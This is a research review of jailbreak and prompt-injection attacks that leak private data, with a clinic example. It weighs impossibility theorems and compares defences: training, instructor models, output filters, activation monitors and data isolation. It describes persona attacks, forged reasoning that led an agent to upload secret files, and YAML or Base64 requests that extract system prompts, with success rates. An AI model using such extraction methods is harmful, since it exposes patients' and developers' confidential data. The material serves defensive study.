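In *Jailbroken* (2023), Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt gave an older explanation of jailbreaks, with two causes. The first is competing objectives. Training teaches a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to avoid harm, and an attacker can write a prompt in which the first two conflict with the third. For example, if the prompt demands that the reply open agreeably, a refusal would be both disobedient and an unlikely continuation. The second is mismatched generalisation, in which a model can understand inputs, such as encoded text, that its safety training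 did not cover. The two causes correspond roughly to priority failures and recognition failures.

If attacks succeed because a model's objectives compete, its activations should often still indicate that a request is harmful even when it complies. This was apparently true of Falcon-Mamba. Bosco and Srinivasan got the same attack success whether they strengthened refusal for every request or only for those their probe flagged, so the probe must have flagged nearly all of the attacks. The undefended model complied with 81.5% of the persona requests even though its activations contained this information. Strengthening refusal also changed the outcome in most of their tests, as expected if a competing objective had outweighed it.

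RWKV-6 gave the opposite result with a well-known persona prompt. The harm probe fired on every plain harmful request, but on none of the same requests when they were placed inside the persona prompt. This looks like a recognition failure, though the probe may have stopped detecting a signal that was still present in the model. If it is a recognition failure, the same style of attack can cause that failure in one model and a priority failure in another.

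Competing objectives explain forged reasoning less well. If objectives were competing, good justifications should work more often than absurd ones, but they worked about equally often. Role confusion explains this better, because a model trained to act on the conclusions of its own reasoning has no reason to re-examine them. The two accounts can be combined if role confusion affects how much authority a piece of text gets, and competition determines what happens when that text conflicts with something else.

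One example from Ye and colleagues contains both steps. The user had warned the assistant not to run malicious commands hidden in a web page. In its own reasoning, the assistant first noted that uploading secrets was not allowed, but it then adopted the conclusion of the forged reasoning and uploaded the file. A longer warning would have added little, because the assistant had already identified the problem.

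*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of keeping a model off a given subject, an instruction in the prompt and a reduction of the matching direction in the activations. On Gemma models with up to 27 billion parameters, the paper reports that jailbreak prompts defeated the instruction but not the change to the activations. This suggests that jailbreak text competes specifically with other text. A visitor can write a competing instruction, but has no comparable way to undo an operation that the software applies at every token.

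### Whether one weakness explains every style

All these attacks rely on the model reading its whole prompt as a single sequence. But this doesn't show which repair would work, and the measurements suggest that the failure differs between requests.

Forged reasoning and hidden commands in documents work better when the model misjudges the source of the text. A persona makes the model less likely to refuse even though the source is clear. On one model, three kinds of attack still worked 5.0%, 16.5% and 30.0% of the time after the same push towards refusal, and only the persona attack needed a second change. This suggests that the attacks don't all depend on a single internal mechanism, since one correction should then have worked about equally well on each.

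Ordinary requests to paraphrase or summarise probably expose private details for another reason. Nobody has measured their effect inside a model, so the evidence is behavioural. These requests don't forge a role, set up a persona or ask the model to ignore a rule. The paraphrase tests by Deniz and colleagues also had no privacy instruction to override, and GPT-5's redaction results suggested that it could identify the details it disclosed.

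With a privacy instruction in the prompt, a summary of Keller's record conflicts with the developer's rule, but the model has to recognize the conflict. It may fail to do so even if it can identify the private details when asked, as gpt-4.1-mini could in the tests by Wen and colleagues. A perfect instruction hierarchy would not prevent this failure, because ranking only matters once the model treats two instructions as conflicting. Mentioning summaries in the privacy instruction, or having the model check its draft against the rule, would be more likely to help.

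### From harmful content to private records

Training usually establishes a model's refusal to help with a crime, while the rule against disclosing Keller's diagnosis exists only in the prompt. The two refusals may therefore have little in common inside the model. Even if the model answers "I can't help with that" in both cases, the refusal to disclose the diagnosis could come from the same direction as the other refusal or from a much weaker one.

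Bosco and Srinivasan found that Codestral-Mamba-7B, a programming model with little safety training, rarely refuses anything, even though a probe separated harmful from harmless requests perfectly. Strengthening the refusal direction never produced a refusal. The replies stayed the same until the direction was strengthened enough to break them. A model could likewise identify a diagnosis as private but have very little tendency to withhold it.

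The experiment in which gpt-oss-20b uploads secrets is the most relevant to private data, because a successful attack sends a confidential file out of the system. It supports the concern about the clinic's referral letter more than the concern about its visitors. But the prompt in the 1,000 attempts contained no privacy instruction, so the experiment measured how easily a command in a document could take effect, not how easily it could override a rule protecting the file.

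The measurements also cover a limited range of model sizes, with 20 to 120 billion parameters for the role probes and 7 or 8 billion for the work on personas. Outside researchers can't record the activations of the leading proprietary models. They can send those models forged reasoning, which worked on the GPT-5 family in up to about half of cases, but this doesn't prove that the internal cause is the same. The trend in Gemma-4 gives some reason to expect that larger models rank the system prompt more reliably.

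Researchers could test the privacy case directly on an open model by putting patient records and a privacy instruction in the prompt, then requesting the same diagnosis in several styles. Before each reply, they would check whether the model's activations still represent the instruction as the developer's and whether they represent the request as one that would disclose private data. If the model leaked the diagnosis without this second signal, it would have failed to recognize the request as a disclosure. If the signal was present and the model still leaked the diagnosis, researchers could strengthen the signal and see whether the model then withheld it.

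## Mathematical arguments for a limit

Experiments can show that particular prompts fail, but they can't show that every prompt must fail. A few papers try to prove this more general claim. Of these, *TRAP* deals most directly with private data. Its theorem states that if a model can complete a task with private data, no prompt can guarantee that the model will never disclose the data.

### The theorem in TRAP

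The model's input consists of private text $s$ followed by an attack of $N$ tokens, $a_1, \ldots, a_N$. The theorem has two assumptions:

- At each position in the attack, there is an event that triggers a leak. Given the private text and the attack so far, its probability is above some fixed number $\epsilon$, which is greater than zero.
- If the model completes the task, at least one such trigger exists.

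For any model that completes the task, the theorem then states that

$$P(\text{leak}) \;\ge\; 1 - (1 - \epsilon)^N \;\ge\; 1 - e^{-\epsilon N}$$

In words, if each step leaks with a probability above $\epsilon$, the chance of a leak after $N$ steps is at least $1 - (1 - \epsilon)^N$. The proof is short:

1. The chance of no trigger at a given position is at most $1 - \epsilon$.
2. Multiplying over all positions, the chance of no trigger anywhere is at most $(1 - \epsilon)^N$.
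3. The chance of at least one trigger is therefore at least $1 - (1 - \epsilon)^N$, and a trigger implies a leak.

As $N$ grows without limit, the bound approaches 100%. For any real attack, it depends on both numbers:

| $\epsilon$ | $N$ | Minimum chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 63% |
| 0.01 | 500 | 99.3% |
| 0.0001 | 500 | 4.9% |
| 0.000001 | 500 | 0.05% |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 63% |

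The limit's practical importance depends on the size of $\epsilon$, which the theorem does not give. *TRAP* claims that even a very small $\epsilon$ makes a leak almost certain in practice, because long prompts and conversations allow a large $N$. But the bound reaches 95% when $\epsilon N$ is about 3, which takes three million steps if $\epsilon$ is one in a million.

A small $\epsilon$ cannot explain leak rates as high as those in the paper's experiments, although the paper also presents the theorem as the reason its prompts failed. Qwen3-VL-32B leaked 91.2% of fields under the base prompt. A direct request such as "What is the passport number?" has about six tokens. For the bound to reach 91.2% in six steps, the chance of leaking at each step, $\epsilon$, would have to be about a third, which would mean the model readily answers the question.

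### Problems with the proof

The second assumption is supposed to connect completing a task with leaking. *TRAP* argues that a model has to process private tokens to use them, so those tokens must have some probability of appearing in its output. This shows that a leak is possible, but the proof depends on a trigger causing one. If a trigger is itself a leak, the assumption means that every completed task comes with a leak, and the rest of the proof is unnecessary. The benchmark's results also count against that reading. Llama-3.2-11B completed the task for 84 of the 100 text documents and withheld the private value for 22, so it did both for at least six, although in separate requests.

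The multiplication in step 2 is valid only if each position has at least an $\epsilon$ chance of leaking even when no earlier position has leaked, which is a stronger assumption than the paper states. Suppose the clinic's assistant mistakes a visitor for a staff member in 1% of conversations, leaks at every step of those conversations, and never leaks otherwise. Each step then has a 1% chance of a leak. The chance of any leak over 100 steps is also 1%, not the 63% that the multiplication gives, because the same mistake causes all the leaks.

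The argument that $\epsilon$ is above zero comes from softmax, the function that turns a model's score $z_v$ for each token $v$ into a probability:

$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

An exponential is never zero, so every token has a positive probability, including the tokens of a secret the model was never shown. If the clinic kept Keller's telephone number out of the prompt, the assistant could still produce it by chance. With ten unknown, equally likely digits, a random guess would be right once in ten billion attempts. Positive probability alone therefore cannot distinguish prompting from keeping the private value away from the model, the data isolation that *TRAP* recommends because of the theorem.

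If Keller's number were not in the prompt and nothing else hinted at it, the assistant's replies would have the same probabilities whatever the number was, so an attacker could not learn anything from them or recognise a lucky guess. Putting the number in the prompt allows the replies to depend on it, and the correct digits may then be far more likely than any others. A more useful theorem would set a lower limit on how much the replies must depend on the secret for the model to complete its task.

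The theorem also wrongly counts $N$, the number of positions in the attack, when leaks occur in the model's output. A visitor who sends a hundred words and gets a one-line refusal has not had a hundred chances. Counting the reply's tokens would be better, but a telephone number usually takes several tokens in a row. If it took four, each with an independent 1% chance, the whole number would appear once in 100 million attempts. The actual risk would be higher, because a model that has started writing the number will probably finish it. The theorem avoids this problem by counting any single sensitive token as a leak, but the benchmark requires the whole value.

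Many systems also remove unlikely tokens before choosing one. With greedy decoding, only the most likely token can appear. *TRAP* itself used greedy decoding wherever the model allowed it. Other systems sample from a shortened list, such as the 40 most likely tokens or the smallest group whose probabilities add up to 90%. If the word that begins a refusal has a probability of 95%, the second rule removes every alternative. The softmax argument then no longer shows that a leak is possible, but an attacker can still cause one by changing the wording until the private token is one of the likely ones.

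Even without these problems, the theorem's limit would apply to safety training as well as to prompts. *TRAP* applies the same reasoning to safety training, including training on people's ratings of a model's replies, because training also lowers the probability of a leak without making it zero. The theorem therefore gives a developer no reason to expect more protection from training than from a privacy instruction.

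### Repeated attempts

The formula does hold for repeated independent attempts. If a visitor can start a new conversation each time, and every attempt has the same chance $p$ of a leak, the chance of at least one leak in $K$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

Here $K$ counts complete replies. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example of a 1% chance of success per attempt, which becomes about a 60% chance of at least one success over 90 attempts. They warn that the formula may not hold for adaptive attacks or requests that differ in difficulty.

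Another experiment tested repetition without any attack wording. Llama 2-7B-Chat received 50 harmful requests, each repeated 100 times in the same words, and a second language model judged the replies. The judge found no unsafe replies when Llama answered each request once, but with 100 replies per request it found at least one for half of the requests. These failures occurred even though the software removed unlikely tokens throughout. Some may have been false flags, since more replies also gave the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flagged 0.5% of safe replies, it would flag at least one in a set of 100 about 39% of the time. The experiment also used harmful requests, not private data.

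The other half of the requests got no unsafe reply in 100 attempts, which suggests that $p$ differs between requests. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) analysed jailbreak data for 159 harmful requests. The formula fitted each request taken separately, but the average success rate over all the requests rose more slowly because a few were very resistant. Every request eventually succeeded against Llama 3 8B, so the average for that model rose much faster.

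If $p$ varies between protected items, the expected attack success rate (ASR) per target after $K$ attempts is

$$1 - \mathbb{E}\left[(1 - p)^K\right]$$

*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) uses an equivalent formula, in which the chance of a safe reply can also vary with hidden context. These invented figures for 100 patient records show how much the variation matters. The average chance per attempt is 1% in every row:

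| Chance of a leak per attempt | Records obtained after 100 attempts on each |
|---|---|
| 1% for every record | 63 |
| 1.9% for half the records, 0.1% for the rest | 47 |
| 10% for ten records, zero for the rest | 10 |

Using the average chance in the simple formula therefore overstates how many records an attacker will get. The same thing happens in published tests of indirect prompt injection. The table uses results from Anthropic's July 2026 safety report on Claude Opus 5 and, for Claude Opus 4.5, from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The last column shows what the simple formula would predict from the first attempt:

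| Model | ASR, one attempt | ASR, several attempts | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99.2% |

Success rises with repeated attempts in every row, but by less than the simple formula predicts, and the gap is largest after 100 attempts. Rounding could explain part of the small gap for Opus 5.

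Another test in Anthropic's report shows the variation more clearly. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which Claude Opus 5 operated a computer. With the model reasoning first and without extra safeguards, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, or about 15 in total. If every attempt had that chance, about nine of the scenarios would have had at least one success, but only one did. The success rate in that scenario was therefore about 7.5%.

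Those 13 scenarios could still have a success rate above zero, because 200 failures in a row are compatible with a chance of up to about 1.5% per attempt. Willison (2026) discusses a case in which 6,000 attempts on an assistant failed. By the same calculation, the chance per attempt could still be up to about 0.05%, and that limit would apply only to further attempts of the same kind. Willison points out that the failures provide no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach.

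The chance of success also depends on whether the attack is direct or indirect. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on about 0.05% of automated direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. If each attempt of a given type had the same chance of success, an attacker would need about 1,400 direct attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once, but only 18 indirect ones. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different tests, but it still shows that one model doesn't have a single $\epsilon$ for a theorem to use.

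### The argument from mixed behaviour

Instead of repeating a request with the same chance of success each time, an attacker can use a better attack to increase that chance. In an earlier paper, *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour that has a probability above zero.

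They treat a model's output as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1 - \alpha) P_+$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the badly behaved source, $P_-$, before any prompt. A prompt changes the weights according to which source would have been more likely to produce it:

$$\text{new odds of } P_- = \frac{\alpha}{1 - \alpha} \times \frac{P_-(\text{prompt})}{P_+(\text{prompt})}$$

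An attacker therefore writes text that is typical of the bad source and unusual for the good one. The main assumption is that the two sources stay distinguishable however long the prompt becomes. Under this assumption, each sentence from the bad source multiplies the bad source's odds by at least $e^\beta$ on average, where $\beta$ measures how different the sources are.

Suppose $\alpha$ is one in a million and $\beta$ is 5, so that each sentence multiplies the odds by about 148. The weight of the bad source is 0.015% after one sentence, 2.2% after two, 77% after three and 99.8% after four. In general, there is a prompt that brings the model's behaviour within a margin $\eta$ of the bad source's, with a length in sentences of

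$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\eta} + \log 4\right)$$

The length of the text an attacker needs depends on the logarithm of $\alpha$, so making the bad behaviour much rarer protects the model only slightly. In the example, the attacker needs three or four sentences when the behaviour has a one-in-a-million chance. Someone who repeated a request with that chance would need about 700,000 attempts for an even chance of success. If the assumptions hold, this argument is much more worrying for a developer than *TRAP*'s.

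Wolf and colleagues also considered a protective prompt. Its effect is to lengthen the attack that their proof guarantees will work. If the protective prompt has $|s_0|$ sentences, the extra length is

$$\frac{\beta'}{\beta}\,|s_0| + \frac{\sigma}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{|s_0|}{\delta}} + 1$$

where $\beta'$ is an upper limit on the difference between the sources, $\sigma$ measures how much the difference varies, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With their estimates for one behaviour of Llama 2 ($\beta' / \beta = 1.5$ and $\sigma / \beta = 0.35$) and $\delta$ at 0.1, a protective prompt of ten sentences adds about 20 sentences to the guaranteed attack. This is an upper limit, so a much shorter attack might work just as well. When they tried it on Llama 2 13B chat, the model's standard protective prompt delayed the bad behaviour by about one sentence.

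The proof assumes that the protective prompt is a sample of text from the well-behaved source. Refusal examples fit this assumption fairly well, but a privacy instruction fits it less well because it gives the model a rule to follow, and the mixture does not represent rules separately.

The other assumptions are also demanding:

- The bad source has to behave badly after every possible prompt. For the clinic, it would have to tend to disclose private data even when someone only asks about opening hours.
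- The attacker needs text typical of the bad source, which nobody can extract from a real model. Wolf and colleagues trained a separate version of Llama 2 to behave badly and used its text instead.
- The sources have to stay distinguishable. If the difference between them shrinks as the prompt grows, the attack may have to be much longer.

The experiments give the argument some support, since text from the badly behaved version did change the original model's behaviour within a few sentences. But they tested disagreeableness and opposition to immigration, which are general styles of response. Disclosing Keller's diagnosis is a single act that a model could perform without changing its style. The proof also covers only the next sentence of the reply.

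Safety training may not solve the problem either. Wolf and colleagues estimated that $\beta$ was about five times as high for the safety-trained Llama 2 as for the version without that training. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out with the right text.

### Later impossibility results

Later theorems use different assumptions, but as with $\epsilon$, the practical risk depends on a number they take as given. *Mission Impossible* (2024) concludes that jailbreaks cannot be prevented if an attacker can shift the model's output probabilities by a limited amount. It counts a prompt as a jailbreak if the probability of harmful output is at least some small assumed value $p$, so the attacker could need about $1/p$ attempts to get one harmful reply.

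Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, studied defences that rewrite a user's message before the model reads it. They proved that such a defence cannot do all three of the following:

- treat similar messages similarly;
- leave every safe message unchanged;
- make every output strictly safe.

Safe messages can come arbitrarily close to the boundary of what is allowed, so a defence that leaves all of them unchanged, and treats similar messages similarly, must also leave some messages exactly on the boundary unchanged. Under further conditions, a whole region of unsafe messages gets through. The theorem proves that failures exist, but it doesn't estimate how often an attacker would find one.

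The theorem covers defences that rewrite the visitor's message, which a privacy instruction doesn't do. Bhatt and colleagues also state that it does not rule out safety training, output filters, or defences that refuse some safe requests. A developer can therefore avoid the theorem's limit by accepting some unnecessary refusals, which many privacy prompts already cause.

### Comparison with the measured safety ceiling

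With unlimited attempts or unlimited prompt length, the safety ceiling is zero under the arguments of both *TRAP* and Wolf and colleagues. Neither predicts the ceiling for a limited attack, because it depends on quantities that have to be measured. If *TRAP*'s formula held, an $\epsilon$ of 0.01 and 100 steps would cap the chance of keeping a record safe at 37%, while an $\epsilon$ of 0.000001 and 500 steps would cap it at 99.95%. The ceiling of about 55% that Wen and colleagues measured for gpt-4.1-mini falls between these figures, as almost any other result would.

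The formulas are more useful for working out what a measurement cannot establish. The 55% of items kept safe is an average for a single conversation. If every item had the same 45% chance of disclosure each time, only 30% would still be safe after two independent conversations and 5% after five. If some items always leaked and the others never did, 55% would stay safe however often the attacker tried. Both cases would give the same single-conversation average, so the upper limit on protection against a persistent attacker could be anywhere between them.

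To find out, researchers would have to repeat strong attacks many times on each item and record how the success rate varies. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) takes this approach to jailbreaks, treating each attempt as a trial and estimating its chance of success from data. The same method could show how much a better privacy instruction helps. At the clinic, lowering the chance of a leak from 1% to 0.01% per attempt would reduce the risk over 20 attempts from 18% to 0.2%. An attacker with 10,000 attempts would still have a 63% chance of success, so the value of the better instruction would depend partly on how many attempts the clinic allows.

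## Comparisons with training, output filtering and data isolation

Instead of relying on a prompt to protect Keller's record, the clinic could use a model trained to keep such data private, have software check each reply before the visitor sees it, or keep the private values away from the model. Testing these methods on the same task as a prompt helps show where the weakness is. If a trained model leaks as much as one with only a privacy instruction, the weakness is in the model as a whole. If the trained model leaks much less, at least part of the weakness is in prompting.

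### Training the model that answers

Qiao and colleagues, whose benchmark hides a private conclusion in several tool results, also trained Qwen3-32B to finish such tasks without stating the conclusion. The model first learned from examples of safe and complete answers (supervised fine-tuning). It then learned from pairs of answers to the same request, one safe and one flawed, which made the safe kind more likely. This step is called direct preference optimisation (DPO). The comparison used 500 new tasks, with reasoning off:

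| Qwen3-32B | Leak rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy instruction | 78.4% | 98.8% |
| Best of three privacy instructions | 74.0% | 97.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 71.2% | 98.0% |
| Fine-tuning and DPO | 64.8% | 97.4% |

The full training lowered leakage about three times as much as the best instruction did, but the trained model completed seven fewer of the 500 tasks. It still leaked in almost two-thirds of cases.

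The comparison also favours training in two ways. The same procedure generated the training examples and the test tasks, so the model had practised on very similar problems. The model's reasoning was also turned off, and privacy instructions lower leakage much more on this benchmark when reasoning is on.

Tamber and colleagues tested training and a privacy instruction both separately and together, on three small open models. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several replies to a scenario and training makes the better ones more likely. A judge model compared the replies in pairs, guided by human annotators' comments on two other replies to the same scenario. To stop the models from protecting privacy by saying almost nothing, the researchers subtracted points from very short replies. These are the results on 200 test scenarios, as shares of replies:

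| Model | Fault | Neither | Instruction only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Leaked | 63.0% | 62.9% | 40.8% | 34.6% |
| | Left out something useful | 49.4% | 50.4% | 51.9% | 51.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Leaked | 74.6% | 71.2% | 41.2% | 36.8% |
| | Left out something useful | 41.2% | 40.6% | 48.8% | 48.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | Leaked | 56.1% | 52.9% | 28.6% | 17.8% |
| | Left out something useful | 53.4% | 53.2% | 51.2% | 55.5% |

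Training helped far more than the instruction did, and it also made the instruction more effective. The instruction lowered Nemotron's leak rate by 3.2 points before training and 10.8 points afterwards. The models had trained without this instruction in their prompts, so they had not simply learned to obey its wording. Prompting therefore appears limited in small models partly because they respond weakly to privacy instructions, and training can improve that response.

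How much useful information a trained model leaves out depends on what the training rewards. With the rewards used here, only Qwen3-8B clearly left out more. Tamber and colleagues also tried a reward model trained to predict the annotators' preferences and leak labels, but not their omission labels. It lowered Nemotron's leak rate to 27.8%, about the same as in the table, but raised the share of replies missing something useful to 62.4%.

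Training a small model also doesn't make it as good as a more capable one. With training and the instruction, Nemotron's leak rate was close to the 14.5% of GPT-5.5 with the instruction alone, but GPT-5.5 left out something useful in only 17.5% of scenarios, less than a third as often as Nemotron.

Neither study included an attacker. They show that training can reduce accidental leaks, but a visitor who is trying to get the diagnosis might still succeed.

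### Training a second model to give advice

Wen and colleagues did include an attacker, in the same 15 situations where they tested their optimised privacy prompt. They kept gpt-4.1-mini as the assistant's model and compared the prompt with two defences that add a second model. A guard reads each outgoing message and allows or blocks it. An instructor reads what has just arrived and writes advice, such as to share the meeting time but decline to give the ID number. The software adds this advice to the assistant's context before the assistant acts.

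Both the guard and the instructor were versions of Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model than many assistants use. To train the instructor, the researchers collected conversations that had leaked private items and cut each one off just before the advice that had failed. The instructor wrote new advice, the assistant took one more action, and the instructor received a reward based on what the assistant shared:

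$$\text{reward} = \frac{2 n_s}{n_s + n_u + N_s}$$

Here $N_s$ is the number of items the assistant may share, $n_s$ is how many of those it shared, and $n_u$ is how many private items it shared. With two permitted and two private items, sharing only the two permitted items earns 1, sharing everything earns 0.67, and sharing nothing earns 0.

The weakness of this reward is that leaking everything scores much higher than staying silent. An instructor trained with it from the start protected only 45.0% of private items in new situations. Wen and colleagues attribute this to noisy rewards early in training, but the higher score for sharing may also have contributed. They solved the problem by rewarding only privacy for the first 400 of 600 training steps.

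The table shows the share of private items each defence protected against strategic attackers. For the last two columns, the researchers ran a new attack search against each improved defence:

| Defence | Privacy before improvement | Privacy after improvement | Permitted items shared after improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | 11.8% | 55.1% | 87.0% |
| Guard | 14.6% | 50.3% | 81.0% |
| Instructor | 32.3% | 79.5% | 84.5% |

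An easier attack probably does not explain the instructor's improvement from 32.3% to 79.5%, because the attackers had adapted to the instructor both times. The instructor protected 24.4 percentage points more of the private items than the optimised prompt did, but shared 2.5 points less of the permitted ones. The new attacks used the same 15 situations that were used to improve the defences, so the results could be worse in unfamiliar ones.

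The guard did worse partly because it could only block a message. The assistant got an error but wasn't told which item to remove, so it sometimes kept sending similar messages until it gave up. Attackers also got past the guard with small changes, such as asking for an event's title instead of its details.

The assistant's weights never changed, and the instructor's advice reached it as ordinary text. So gpt-4.1-mini could follow privacy text well enough to protect about 80% of the items under attack, if the text was specific to the conversation. The 55.1% was a limit of one fixed prompt, not of the model. Exceeding it required training the instructor, a separate model that the clinic would have to run throughout every conversation.

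A stronger assistant may not need the instructor. Against ordinary attackers in 100 new situations, gpt-4.1 protected 96.2% of private items with the optimised prompt and 95.2% with the instructor. The paper also reports that the instructor raised the much weaker gpt-4.1-nano to about the level of gpt-4.1. However, all three gpt-4.1-nano scores match the gpt-4.1-mini scores from another experiment in the paper. One set was probably copied by mistake, so the claim needs checking.

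### Training models to rank instructions

Instruction-hierarchy training fine-tunes a model to follow the developer's instructions over conflicting ones from the user or a document. Deep and colleagues trace the method to 2024 work by Wallace and colleagues. The "instruction hierarchy" defence that Deep and colleagues used was only a statement in the prompt, so its failure is not evidence about this kind of training.

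Nasr and colleagues ran a closer test in October 2025, when they attacked ordinary Llama and MetaSecAlign, the version trained to resist prompt injection. Without a defensive prompt, the training stopped most of the fixed attacks that worked on ordinary Llama, but an adaptive search, which could revise its attacks, still succeeded in 96% of cases. Prompts often fail in the same way. This shared failure is the best evidence that part of the limit on protection comes from the model as a whole.

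Gemini 4 Argon did much better than Gemini 3.8 Flash in the November 2026 tests by Kurakin and colleagues, which suggests this part of the ceiling isn't fixed. But the two models differ in far more than how they learned to rank instructions, so the improvement can't be attributed to hierarchy training.

None of these tests involved a private record with an instruction to protect it. The useful experiment for the clinic would be to give one model the same privacy instruction before and after hierarchy training, then run new attacks on both versions. The attacks should include requests for a summary or a letter, in which the model may not detect any conflict.

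### An output filter that recorded no leaks

An output filter checks a reply after the model has written it. In April 2026, Deep and colleagues tested a simple one, which blocks any reply that contains a piece of the system prompt. They ran three campaigns against the filter alone and three against a combination of the filter and all their other defences. Each campaign had 5,000 attacks, and none recorded a leak. (The paper gives the total as 15,000 attacks, but six such campaigns make 30,000.)

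The result is much weaker than it looks, because the filter and the scoring searched for nearly the same thing. The scoring counted only exact copies of text from the system prompt, and the filter would block almost any reply that contained one. An encoded secret would get past the filter and the scoring would miss it too, so the experiment could report zero leaks no matter how many encoded secrets got out.

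The scoring also steered the attacking program away from the filter's weakness. After each round, the program developed the requests with the highest scores. An encoded secret scored zero, the same as a refusal, which gave the program no signal to build on the request that produced it. A real attacker who recognised the encoding would build on that request.

Deep and colleagues conclude that the filter was the only defence that held, though they acknowledge that both the filter and the scoring miss paraphrases and encodings. The experiment supports the narrower claim that software reliably stops exact copies, whatever an attacker persuades the model to write. This advantage over a prompt is most useful for access keys, because nobody can paraphrase a random string.

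A diagnosis is much harder to filter. A filter that blocks the word "diabetes" would miss a reply about Keller's blood sugar, and would also stop the assistant from sending another patient a leaflet on diabetes. The filter could also give the diagnosis away. If a visitor gets the assistant to name several illnesses in separate replies, the one that is blocked shows which illness is in the record. With 20 possible illnesses, an attacker who had the assistant name half of the remaining ones each time would need at most five replies.

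The study did not measure how often the filter blocked a proper answer, so its effect on usefulness is unknown. This rate would depend on how long a match must be to trigger the filter. Blocking very short matches would stop many ordinary sentences, but requiring long ones would let parts of a secret through.

### Requests that change the form of a secret

An exact-match filter misses more leaks when models readily rewrite a secret in another form. Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, tested how readily seven models do this. They wrote 80 system prompts with confidential content and kept the 46 that did not leak when requested directly. They then requested each prompt in various formats, and another model judged whether the reply disclosed any of the prompt, including in paraphrase or code.

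Attacks usually worked best when the requested format kept the words intact. When asked for YAML, a common format for configuration files, GPT-4.1-mini disclosed something from 95.7% of the prompts and Gemini-2.5-flash from 60.9%. For Base64, an encoding that leaves none of the original words visible, the rates were 8.7% and 4.3%. A filter would catch many of the YAML leaks but none of the Base64 ones, so the remaining leaks would be less common but still too frequent to ignore.

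Sahu and colleagues also had a reasoning model rewrite each system prompt as a list of explicit rules. In their example, the new prompt forbids revealing any part of the secret or anything that could help reconstruct it, and ranks that rule above every user request. It doesn't name any encoding. With these prompts, GPT-4.1-mini's rate for YAML fell from 95.7% to 63.0%, and Gemini-2.5-flash's from 60.9% to 4.3%.

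The study did not test a filter, but its results allow a rough estimate of what one would add. The table assumes that a filter catches every leak in a structured file or log format, and misses every leak that changes the characters or replaces them with symbols. It shows the attack success rate (ASR) per target for the most effective group of formats that would remain:

| Model | Original prompt | Rewritten prompt | Original prompt and filter | Rewritten prompt and filter |
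|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 97.8% | 67.4% | 41.3% | 6.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 95.7% | 43.5% | 65.2% | 28.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 73.9% | 13.0% | 30.4% | 2.2% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 97.8% | 80.4% | 78.3% | 78.3% |

On three of the four models, combining the better prompt with the filter would work much better than using either alone, because each prevents leaks that the other misses. The filter stops exact copies of the secret, which GPT-4.1-mini still produced often with the better prompt. The better prompt makes the model less likely to encode the secret, and the filter can't detect encoded copies. LLaMA-3-8B gains nothing from the combination, since the better prompt did not reduce its leaks in altered characters.

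These estimates are probably too low, because an attacker could try more than one group of formats and a filter would miss paraphrases even in a configuration file. The requests were also fixed in advance, and the researchers did not measure whether the new prompts made the models less useful. The table leaves out the study's other three models because their group figures are averages over the formats, while the figures for the four models shown appear to count a prompt as leaked if any format in the group worked.

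A filter could also check the model's internal activations for signs of disclosure instead of searching its text. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sanitize Your Responses*, attach a small classifier that reads these activations as the model writes each token. If the average probability of a privacy violation over the last few tokens passes a threshold, the software interrupts the reply and has the model rewrite that part. In tests on four models and three kinds of privacy leak, they report better protection than earlier methods with little extra computation.

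Such a monitor could catch an encoded secret if the activations still mark it as a disclosure. They may not, since a persona prompt stopped a similar probe from detecting harmful requests in one of the models Bosco and Srinivasan studied. Averaging over several tokens reduces false alarms but delays the interruption, so the first part of a short secret could reach the visitor unless the software holds back the latest words. The developer also needs access to the model's activations, which vendors of proprietary models usually don't provide.

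### Keeping private values away from the model

Private field isolation prevents the model from reading the private value at all. *TRAP* recommends it on the basis of its theorem about prompts, but the method makes sense without the theorem. For Keller's telephone number, it would work like this:

1. Software replaces the number in her record with a placeholder that names the type of field, and stores the real number in a table that the model cannot access.
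2. The model reads the record and writes the placeholder into a tool call, for example to send a reminder.
3. The tool looks up the placeholder, finds the real number and sends the message.

However a visitor asks for the number, the model can only give the placeholder, because the number is not in its input.

*TRAP* compared three versions of this method with unmasked documents. The "Oracle" version had the exact location of every private field, even in images. Every model tested with it scored 90% or above on privacy, and task accuracy stayed close to the level without masking. No privacy instruction in the same benchmark achieved both results.

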